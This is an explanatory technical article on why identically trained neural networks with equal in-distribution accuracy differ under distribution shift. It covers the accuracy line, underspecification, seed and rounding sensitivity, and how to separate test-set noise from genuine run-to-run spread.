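# Differences between training runs on shifted data when in-distribution accuracy is equal

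## Equal test accuracy, unequal accuracy on new data

Training a neural network involves chance, so two models produced by the same procedure can perform equally well on familiar data but quite differently on data from a new source. A standard example is Camelyon17, a benchmark for detecting tumour in images of lymph-node tissue. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports that when the benchmark's makers trained one network design from scratch with ten random seeds, accuracy at hospitals absent from training varied widely between seeds. When they chose the stopping point of training by scores on the familiar hospitals, the ten networks had nearly equal accuracy there but still differed by many percentage points at the new one.

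A *recipe* is everything that defines a training procedure except its random numbers. It consists of the data, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). A *run* is one execution of a recipe and produces one trained model. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, and so determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The ten Camelyon17 networks come from ten runs of one recipe.

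A *distribution* is the hypothetical unlimited supply that examples are drawn from, here tissue patches from certain hospitals with their own scanners and stains. *In-distribution accuracy* is the share of correct answers on new data from the same distribution as the training data. *Shifted accuracy* is the share of correct answers on data from a different distribution, such as patches from a hospital that contributed no training data. A test set is finite, so it only estimates the *true accuracy*, which is the accuracy on an unlimited sample.

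Developers also keep a *validation set*, labelled data that they don't train on but use to make choices such as when to stop training. It normally comes from the training distribution. A *shifted validation set* comes from outside that distribution, for example from a fourth hospital, and is kept separate from the final test data.

A model may score low at a new hospital because the new images are harder for any model, so a low score does not prove that the model is faulty. Comparing training runs avoids this problem because all the runs are tested on the same images.

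### The accuracy line

Classical learning theory hardly limits how far apart such runs could drift. Its guarantees take the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where f is the model, D the training distribution, D′ the shifted one and d a measure of the distance between them. With a distance of 0.3, a model at 95% in distribution may land anywhere from 65% to 100% on the shifted data. Two equally good runs could sit 35 points apart without troubling the theorem.

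In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. They tested each model on one test set from D and another from D′, then plotted it as a point with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. They generally did not average over seeds, so each point usually represents a single training run. On many pairs of datasets, the points lie close to a straight line, the *accuracy line*, so a model's shifted accuracy can be predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. The line usually lies below the diagonal, which means that the models are less accurate on the shifted data.

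The straightness depends on the scale of the axes. Accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages can hold over only part of the range. Miller and colleagues therefore pass both accuracies through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors. The line then reads

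Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b.

On a hypothetical line with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 80% accuracy in distribution has about 63% on the shifted data, a model with 95% has about 87%, and a model with 99% has about 97%. The offset is the same for all three models, but the loss in accuracy shrinks from 17 percentage points to 2.

A model's vertical distance from the line is the difference between its shifted accuracy and the shifted accuracy the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. Researchers call a positive distance *effective robustness*. Comparing models on this distance can give a different result from comparing them on shifted accuracy alone. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, found that larger models had higher shifted accuracy but also higher in-distribution accuracy. After removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy,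 it found a negative correlation (−0.358) between size and shifted accuracy in one model family, DeiT3.

The line predicts the same accuracy on shifted data for two runs with equal in-distribution accuracy, so any difference between them appears as a vertical gap. The size of that gap in percentage points depends on the accuracy level. A gap of 0.2 on the probit scale is about 8 percentage points near 50% accuracy and less than 2 near 95%.

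*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that the usual measure of how closely models follow the line is R², the share of the vertical variance that the fitted line accounts for. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers collected by closely following the original method. R² is 0.996 for 219 models on a similar remake of the ImageNet photograph collection, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years.

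These figures don't directly measure how much runs of one recipe differ. The models vary enormously in quality, so the total variance is large, and even a tiny unexplained share of it may not be a tiny gap in accuracy. As a made-up example, suppose that shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the probit scale. An R² of 0.995 then leaves a residual standard deviation of 0.05, or roughly 0.9 of a percentage point for a model near 90%. That is small, though some comparisons between methods are decided by smaller differences.

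Miller and colleagues also conjecture that, for a shift such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained by minimising error on the training distribution has a shifted accuracy within one percentage point of the line's prediction. If so, two runs with equal true in-distribution accuracy could differ by at most two points on the shifted data.

Their candidate explanation for the line is a toy model, and it also shows what would have to happen for runs to leave it. Two classes form spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. The shift changes the mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation to γσ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length one is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ) on the original data. On the shifted data the probability is Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ)). Applying Φ⁻¹ to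 both gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

The first term is a line with slope α/γ. The second is the vertical distance from that line, which depends on how much the learned direction θ overlaps with the direction of the shift. If Δ is independent of θ, the overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and is close to zero for data with many dimensions. This result depends on the independence assumption. Two runs can have the same θ·μ but different θ·Δ, so when a shift falls along a direction on which runs differ, the theorem does not limit how far apart their accuracies on the shifted data can be.

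The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is an empirical regularity with known exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a poor linear fit (R² of 0.44) when they added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, and a much better fit (R² of 0.93) when the noise had the same covariance as the images. On Camelyon17, they found no precise linear relationship. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

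In other cases, higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five datasets besides Camelyon17. Its Camelyon17 plots include classifiers from a training method designed to produce variety, and some of these have lower in-distribution accuracy but higher shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues deliberately produced an inverse relation. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised the corrupted labels, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive without the corruption, and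 positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks memorised the corrupted labels. Because the label noise was so heavy, the result is better evidence that the relation can be inverse than that it often is.

A backward slope, where shifted accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, also differs from scatter. If the slope is clean, in-distribution accuracy still predicts shifted accuracy, so runs that tie on in-distribution accuracy should also tie on shifted accuracy, whereas with scatter they may differ.

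### Underspecification and structural failure

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) gives the usual explanation for why models with equal test accuracy differ in accuracy on new data. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest that the model's design allows. A held-out test set from the training distribution measures only this expected loss, so it cannot distinguish between these predictors.

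This causes problems when members of 𝓕* follow rules that give the same predictions on the training distribution but different ones outside it. It does no harm when two networks have quite different weights but make the same predictions on every input.

Suppose that cell shape and stain colour each predict the correct label in 97% of patches from the training hospitals, and that both are wrong on the same remaining 3%, so combining them doesn't improve accuracy. A network that relies on shape and one that relies on colour will both score 97%. At a hospital where stain colour carries no information about the label, the first network will still score 97%, while the second will fall to 50%. The random seed may determine which network a developer gets.

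D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with *structural failure*, in which the best in-distribution predictor has to use a misleading feature. The imaginary case would become structural if shape alone gave 90% accuracy and shape with colour gave 97%. Minimising error would then favour using colour in every run, and every run that did so would lose accuracy when colour stopped being informative. Their real example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information not in the photograph, so a predictor that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on the training distribution. The ink is unlikely to be present in the clinic, where the network is meant to help with the diagnosis.

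Identically trained models should fail alike on shifted data if the failure is structural, and diverge if the training recipe is underspecified. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times with small changes, usually to the seed, and confirm that the in-distribution scores are nearly equal before comparing results on shifted data. They also check whether the runs that do better on shifted data are just the ones that do slightly better in distribution. If so, the threshold for treating scores as equal was too loose, and the runs may differ only along the usual trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy.

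The two failures can occur together. The runs may lose an average of 15 points because of a feature that every good model uses, and individual runs may fall 5 points above or below that average because of features that only some of them use. The spread is a separate measurement and can't be inferred from the size of the average loss.

Divergence between retrained models is evidence of underspecification, but agreement does little to rule it out, because ordinary training may keep returning to the same small part of 𝓕*. D'Amour and colleagues call their procedure conservative for this reason. *Predicting is not Understanding* illustrates the problem by freezing a trained Camelyon17 network and retraining only the final classifier. Ordinary training gave essentially the same accuracy with every seed, but a method that seeks out different solutions produced a wider range of accuracies than fully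 retraining the network with different seeds. The frozen features therefore allowed different solutions that changing the classifier's seed did not find.

### What a gap between two runs can mean

Suppose two runs both score 95% in distribution, but at a new hospital one scores 82% and the other 74%. The eight-point gap could have less interesting causes than the first run having learned something sounder about tumours.

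One is *test-set noise*, the part of the spread that arises because the test set is finite. Two runs with the same true accuracy make mistakes on different images, so one can easily score higher on a small sample by chance. D'Amour and colleagues had to consider this when they compared ten runs of a network that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between runs within some skin types than it did overall. To see how much of this variation chance could explain, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured it again. For one skin type, with 437 images, the observed variation was well within the range that shuffling produced (p = 0.29). For another, with 798 images, it was harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03). They are right to treat these results as exploratory, since one p-value of 0.03 among four skin types is modest evidence.

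The variation left after removing test-set noise is *genuine spread*, the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs of one recipe on a given distribution. A larger test set measures it more precisely but does not reduce it. For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds variation between seeds to the usual sampling error as a separate term, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under that assumption, a one-point difference between two methods is highly likely to yield a false claim of superiority, however many cases the test set holds. The 0.01 is uncertain because it comes from published standard deviations of between 0.002 and 0.024, on test sets of 16 to 188 cases. At that size, some of the measured variation is probably test-set noise, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation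 on larger sets.

A real gap between runs can also be specific to the one shifted domain in the test. The final test in Camelyon17 consists of ten slides from a single hospital, chosen because its images looked the most distinctive. The run that is more accurate there may be less accurate at another hospital if it has learned a rule that happens to suit one laboratory's stain. Finding out would require data from more hospitals. More patches from the same ten slides would not be enough, because patches from one slide resemble one another and add less information than their number suggests.

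The scatter on the accuracy plot could also come from either seeds or recipes, because the plot includes models trained with different recipes. If the Camelyon17 scatter came only from seeds, and their effects were independent, averaging ten runs of each model would have cut the scatter's standard deviation to about a third. Miller and colleagues averaged over ten runs and still found high variability. Either the recipes differ in how well they suit the new hospital, or the seeds scatter the runs so widely that a third of the effect is still large.

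## How one training recipe produces different solutions

When the training data don't fully determine the solution, the random starting point often determines the rest. A model with two weights is enough to show how.

### A model with two weights

The model predicts a number y from two inputs by computing w1·x1 + w2·x2. In the training data, both inputs always equal y. The squared error on a training example is therefore

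(y − w1·x1 − w2·x2)² = (1 − (w1 + w2))² · y²,

and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Here the error depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step adds the same amount to both. The sum moves to 1, while the difference d = w1 − w2 stays at its initial value. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2), with d = 0.6. A run that starts at (−0.3, 0.3) ends at (0.2, 0.8), with d = −0.6. Both runs end with zero error on the training distribution.

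Suppose x2 flips sign, so that x1 = y but x2 = −y. The prediction becomes d·x1, and the squared error becomes (1 − d)² · y². For y = 1, this is 0.16 when d = 0.6 and 2.56, or sixteen times as large, when d = −0.6. If only the sign of the prediction matters, the run with d = 0.6 gets every shifted example right, while the run with d = −0.6 gets them all wrong.

Starting all runs with weights near zero makes their solutions more similar. Suppose y is always 1 or −1, and the initial weights are drawn from independent normal distributions with mean 0. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the squared error on shifted data averages 1.5 across runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the error averages 1.005, with a standard deviation of 0.14. However, a model that always outputs 0 also has an error of 1, and the smaller initial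 weights eliminate the runs with very low errors as well as those with very high ones. If the weights start at exactly zero, every run ends at w1 = w2 = 0.5 and has a shifted error of 1.

The spread would also vanish if every run started near (0.5, −0.5), and every run would then succeed. Runs can therefore agree at any level of shifted accuracy. Their agreement also depends on the measure. If the sign of the output is the answer, tiny initial weights shrink the spread in squared error but not the spread in accuracy, because d = 0.001 gives 100% shifted accuracy and d = −0.001 gives 0%.

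Real training data usually contain a few examples that separate the two inputs. Suppose that x2 = −y in 1% of the training examples. Gradient descent then also moves d towards 1, but the gap 1 − d closes 99 times more slowly than the gap between the weights' sum and 1. When the sum has covered 99% of its distance, the gap 1 − d is still about 95% of its initial size. At that point, the run that started at d = −0.6 gets the sign right on 99% of the training distribution and on none of the shifted data, while the run that started at d = 0.6 gets it right on all of both. Much longer training would bring both runs to d = 1. Whether such runs differ on shifted data therefore depends partly on when training stops, and a developer who watches only in-distribution accuracy has little reason to continue.

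### An epidemic, random features and genetic scores

D'Amour and colleagues find the same indeterminacy in three models that are simple enough to take apart. The first is the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time for which a person stays infectious. At the beginning almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts fix that difference and nothing else, much as the training data in the two-weight model fix only a sum.

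The forecast depends on β and D separately. For example, β = 0.6 with an infectious period D of 2 days and β = 0.15 with a D of 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. But by the model's formula, the peak share of the population infected at once is about 1.5% in the first case and about 30% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so its equations were exactly right and only its two parameters were unknown. They fitted both parameters to the early infections by gradient descent. Parameter pairs that fitted equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the initial value of D determined which pair the fit returned. Drawing that initial value from a different distribution changed the distribution of forecasts. The spread across runs therefore doesn't measure how uncertain a forecaster should be, since it partly reflects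 an arbitrary choice of starting point. Epidemiologists who advise on policy avoid this problem by using outside information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

In the epidemic and in the two-weight model, a fixed starting point would make all runs agree, but it doesn't when the randomness has another source. A *random-feature model* is a network with one hidden layer that computes θᵀσ(Wx), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Its first-layer weights W keep their random initial values, and training adjusts only the output weights θ. With more hidden units than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues use the smallest, which gradient descent finds when θ starts at zero. Two runs then differ only in W.

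The analysis covers the limit in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples all grow in fixed proportion. Almost every draw of W leads to the same *risk* (expected squared error) on the training distribution, but the prediction functions are about as different as that risk permits. For a given draw W₀, some small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples the risk of the network built on W₀ but barely affects a network built on another draw. Simulations with 80 inputs agree with the formulas.

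The shift in this result is adversarial, since constructing it requires knowing W₀. A natural shift, such as a new scanner in a hospital, is not chosen to hurt one particular seed. In this model, a shift chosen independently of W₀ would affect all draws about equally, because even the shift aimed at W₀ hardly hurts a network with independent weights. The analysis establishes that each run has its own weak direction, but whether natural shifts ever lie along such directions has to be measured.

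The genetic example uses real data. A *polygenic risk score* predicts a trait as a weighted sum of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so they are nearly interchangeable as predictors, like x1 and x2 in training. Geneticists commonly sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predicted the pressure inside the eye from age, sex, body mass index and one variant from each of 129 clusters. One score used the variants selected by PLINK, a standard tool, and the other 999 used a random variant from each cluster.

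Each score was fitted to 82,309 people from the UK Biobank who were classed as British by genetic similarity. The 1,000 scores did about equally well on 9,662 other British people. Their performance varied far more on 14,898 people outside that group, although most still improved on predictions from age, sex and body mass index alone. PLINK's choice was slightly better than the random ones on British people and no better on the others. Across the 1,000 scores, the rank correlation between British and non-British performance was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20).

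That correlation means British results are nearly useless for picking a score that transfers well. It doesn't measure how much the scores differ, and it would be low in any case, because the scores are almost equally accurate on British people and so are hard to rank. The 1,000 scores are also not runs in the sense used here. They differ in their input variables, which are part of the recipe, and the fitting method has a single solution for each set of variables, so a new seed would change nothing. The example still shows that an arbitrary choice between near-duplicates can affect results elsewhere without a visible effect in distribution. In a deep network, the seed may determine choices of that kind.

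### Where chance enters a deep network

The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The order matters because each update uses only a small batch of them. *Data augmentation* randomly alters images during training, for instance by flipping or cropping them, and some recipes use *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.

Rounding error is a less obvious source of differences between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the value of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Graphics processors often let that order vary for speed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Setting a random seed doesn't control this variation. The library they tested, cuDNN, can only turn it off,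 which made the operations about 15% slower.

Summers and Dinneen compared these sources by varying one at a time. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 a hundred times, reaching about 90% accuracy. They recorded the standard deviation of accuracy and also *disagreement*, the share of test images on which two runs give different answers.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement |
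|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level rounding (cuDNN) | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

All four sources together give a standard deviation of 0.26 points, hardly more than any single source. If each source contributed separately, the variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. For this recipe, there is therefore no good way to divide the spread into a share from the initial weights and a share from the order of examples, because each source alone produces nearly all of it.

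### Sensitivity to one changed weight

The last row of the table suggests why very different sources of randomness have such similar effects. Summers and Dinneen changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that the computer's number format allows, and kept everything else identical. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one *epoch* (a full pass through the training data), by 2.33 after two and by 10.42 after three. The gap had almost closed by the end of training, when the two networks scored 90.0% and 90.12%, but runs that begin this close together still disagree on about a tenth of the test images. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all sets off the same divergence.

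Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the finding with a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10, using separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. Across 4,000 runs of 64 epochs each, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three did. He then multiplied a single random weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on an average of 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

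The effect of a tiny change depends on how long training lasts. In Jordan's short runs, altering one weight led to disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for a new seed, and fixing two of the three sources of randomness did reduce the variance. A tiny change apparently needs time to grow to its full effect. The effect also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify with about 99% accuracy, Summers and Dinneen found 0.30% disagreement after a one-bit change and 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied. On ImageNet, the two figures were almost equal, at 20.6% and 20.7%.

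All these figures come from ordinary test images with no shift, and networks can disagree on many images yet have similar accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 images, 5.14% disagreement is 514 images, while the standard deviation of accuracy in Jordan's 64-epoch runs is about 16 images. Most of the disagreements cancel out in the accuracy totals because each network is right on some images that the other gets wrong. The experiments therefore show that tiny causes produce different networks, but not whether those networks would differ in accuracy at a new hospital.

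This instability is a separate mechanism from the one in the two-weight model, where training preserves the initial difference d exactly, so a tiny difference stays tiny. Summers and Dinneen saw the same in linear classifiers, where a one-bit change altered no test predictions. When they added a single hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to between 0.14 and 0.28 points. Deep networks amplify small differences, so even runs with practically identical initial weights can reach different solutions.

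Both mechanisms may be at work when runs diverge on shifted data. Jordan cites an analysis of logistic regression, a linear classifier, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) found that shifts to kinds of input absent from training can cause more variation between runs than shifts within the range of the training data, because the predictions depend more on the initial weights. In the two-weight model, d plays this role. If training is also unstable, nobody can control d by choosing the initial weights carefully.

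Training runs could end with different weights and still compute much the same function, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. The disagreement figures already count against this possibility, and Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) test it more directly in *The Butterfly Effect*. They train two copies of a network with identical batches, augmentation and arithmetic, and disturb one copy once. They then move in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and record how far the training loss rises above the values at the two ends. This rise is called the *barrier*, and a high barrier means that the copies have settled in separate low-loss regions.

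Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between two copies of a network. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might still align them. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate more slowly made training more stable but did not remove the effect. Training was far more stable from pretrained weights than from random ones.

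The evidence on timing is less consistent. Kwok and colleagues found that the same disturbance produced much lower barriers when it came only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, at 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Summers and Dinneen trained their runs identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting a source of randomness vary, and the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when it varied from the start. Two differences between the experiments probably explain this. Kwok and colleagues disturbed each run once, whereas a new data order introduces differences at every step. Their result is also about barriers, not accuracy, and networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual images. If so, the start of training largely determines which low-loss region a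 run reaches, and later randomness still changes individual predictions within that region.

### What fixing the seed achieves

Many developers fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results. If the arithmetic is also deterministic, the same code on the same hardware returns the same network. This repeatability helps developers find bugs, and the experiments with one altered weight require it. But a repeatable result may still depend on the seed as well as on the data and the recipe. In the two-weight model, a seed that gives d = −0.6 does so on every run, and the resulting model always fails on the shifted data.

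When two recipes are trained with the same seed, the difference between their scores contains about as much random variation as if the seeds had been unrelated. Any change to the recipe alters the weights in the first steps, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 are unstable enough for that to lead to a different solution.

Supporting a claim about a training recipe therefore requires runs with several random seeds. Even if a hundred runs agree, there may be other solutions that fit the training data just as well but that none of the runs reached.

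## Separating test-set noise from real differences between runs

The standard deviation of test-set accuracy across ten runs of one recipe combines real differences between the runs with test-set noise. The ten accuracies alone aren't enough to separate the two, but we can do it with each run's answers to individual examples, because a real difference makes some runs right or wrong on many examples at once.

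### Independent and shared errors

Let Cᵢ equal 1 when a run classifies test example i correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The run's accuracy is the average of Cᵢ over the n examples. The test set stays the same for every run, so Cᵢ varies only because the seed does. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of accuracy across runs into two terms:

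Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/n²) · Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

This is the ordinary rule for the variance of a sum. An example that 70% of runs get right contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the first sum. The covariance of two examples is positive when runs that get one right are more likely to get the other right.

The first sum has n entries of at most 0.25 each, so after division by n² it can't exceed 0.25/n, a limit that shrinks as the test set grows. The second sum runs over n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and after division it is almost exactly the average covariance between two examples, however large n is. A larger test set therefore averages out independent errors but not shared ones.

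Even very weak dependence between errors on different images can cause most of the variation in accuracy across runs. Suppose that a run has a 90% chance of classifying each of 10,000 images correctly. If errors are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across runs. An average covariance of 0.0001, which is a correlation of about 0.001 between images, adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. This correlation is too small to notice by looking at pairs of images, but a network that relies on stain colour could easily produce it at a new hospital by misclassifying all the patches with an unfamiliar stain.

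Jordan proves that the variance of true accuracy across runs exactly equals the expected covariance between two examples drawn independently from the distribution. On an unlimited test set, the first term would vanish and only the covariance would remain.

### Estimating the genuine spread

For a finite test set drawn at random, Jordan shows that the variance of test accuracy is on average

(1 − 1/n) · (variance of true accuracy) + (1/n) · (average variance of a single example).

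The raw variance therefore tends to overstate the genuine one. Rearranging gives an unbiased estimator:

genuine variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [Var(test accuracy) − (1/n²) · Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ)].

Its square root estimates the genuine spread. The right-hand side also equals the average covariance over all pairs of different test examples. The covariance formula in Jordan's appendix counts every pair twice, so it gives double this value. The proof doesn't require answers to be either right or wrong, and the estimator also works for squared errors.

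To use it, a developer needs to know which examples each run got right, for at least two runs. Published accuracies aren't enough. Dividing by R − 1 when computing both variances, where R is the number of runs, makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. A single estimate can still be far off, and it can even be negative. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with ten seeds and tested it on SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.11 points, while the single-example term corresponded to 0.13, so the estimated covariance term was negative. A true variance can't be negative, so the sensible reading is that the ten runs gave no sign of real differences between runs.

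In this invented example of the calculation, a developer tests four runs on two sets of ten images, A and B. Every run classifies images 1 to 6 correctly in both sets, and the table gives the results for images 7 to 10.

| Run | Set A, images 7–10 | Accuracy on A | Set B, images 7–10 | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 90% | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 100% |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | 90% | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 100% |
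| 3 | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✗ | 70% | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 60% |
| 4 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ | 70% | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 60% |

In both sets, exactly two of the four runs get each of the last four images right. Each of these images has a sample variance of 1/3, so the four sum to 4/3, and dividing by n² = 100 gives 0.0133. The variance of the accuracies on set A is also 0.0133, so subtracting gives an estimated genuine spread of zero, despite a 20-point gap between runs. On set B the variance of the accuracies is 0.0533. Subtracting 0.0133 and multiplying by 10/9 gives 0.044, and the square root of this is an estimated genuine spread of about 21 points.

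The images are equally hard in both sets, and only the pattern of errors differs. In set B, a run that gets one hard image right gets all of them right. In set A, each run gets images 7 and 8 both right or both wrong, but gets exactly one of images 9 and 10 right, so the positive and negative covariances cancel.

### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

Jordan applied the estimator to 60,000 runs of the 9-layer CIFAR-10 network, each trained for 64 epochs. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. The standard deviation was 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 that fully independent errors would have produced. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.033 points, so its variance is about a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy.

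Across the 60,000 networks, errors on different test images were nearly independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

A seed that is lucky on such a test set therefore has little advantage on new images. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and ranked the runs by their accuracy on one half. On the other half, the top quarter were only 0.02 points better than the average of all runs, and the best run was not above average. A developer who retrains this network many times and keeps the run with the highest score is fitting the seed to the test set.

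This result depends on the training recipe. After only 4 epochs of training, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.56 points. Independent errors explained 0.22 points, and the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52. The learning rate also matters. When Jordan doubled it from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold.

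The contrast is clearer in fine-tuned language models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Across runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 1,725 test examples was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The estimated standard deviations of the real differences between runs were 0.21 and 2.08 points. Subtracting the variances leaves about 0.8 points of test-set noise for both models, so nearly all of the extra variation in the larger model is real. Trying several seeds is therefore worthwhile for the larger model but nearly useless for the smaller one.

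The test data in these experiments came from the training distribution. Jordan estimates that the real spread between runs is several times larger on shifted versions of ImageNet than on ordinary ImageNet images.

### Quicker checks

Many papers give accuracies but no answers to individual examples. The *binomial formula* then gives a rough ceiling on the noise. It treats every answer as a coin flip with the same chance p of being right, which makes the variance p(1 − p)/n. Real examples differ in difficulty. If pᵢ is the share of runs that get example i right and p the average of these shares, then

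p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across examples.

Only the first part on the right contributes to the noise term, so the binomial formula overstates the noise unless all examples are equally hard. On CIFAR-10, Jordan found that the formula overstated the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

The formula can therefore support a claim that runs really differ, but it can't refute one. With 1,000 shifted images and 75% accuracy, test-set noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, test-set noise is a poor explanation. If they have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the formula can't show whether the runs really differ, because the actual noise may be well below 1.4 points.

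For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a sharper rule, which requires the runs as a group to be *calibrated*. This means that among images to which a share q of runs gives a certain label, a share q really have that label. A run then has probability 2q(1 − q) of being wrong on such an image, since it errs either by giving the label wrongly or by withholding it wrongly. The variance of Cᵢ is q(1 − q), exactly half of that. Averaged over the test set, the noise term becomes

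error rate / (2n).

Jordan tested the rule on 511 two-class tasks made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes in different ways, and the rule predicted the variance between runs with an R² of 0.996. With k classes, calibration guarantees only a lower bound of error/(kn) on the variance. For the ten-class CIFAR-10 network, that bound corresponds to 0.075 points, about half of the actual noise.

The rule needs only one run, which is enough to estimate the error rate. It is risky on shifted data, where calibration is not guaranteed. Suppose 90% of runs classify each patch in a group as tumour, but only half the patches are tumour. The error rate is 50%, so the rule gives a variance of 0.25 per patch. The actual variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the rule overstates it almost threefold. A developer with several runs can measure the single-example variances and does not need the rule.

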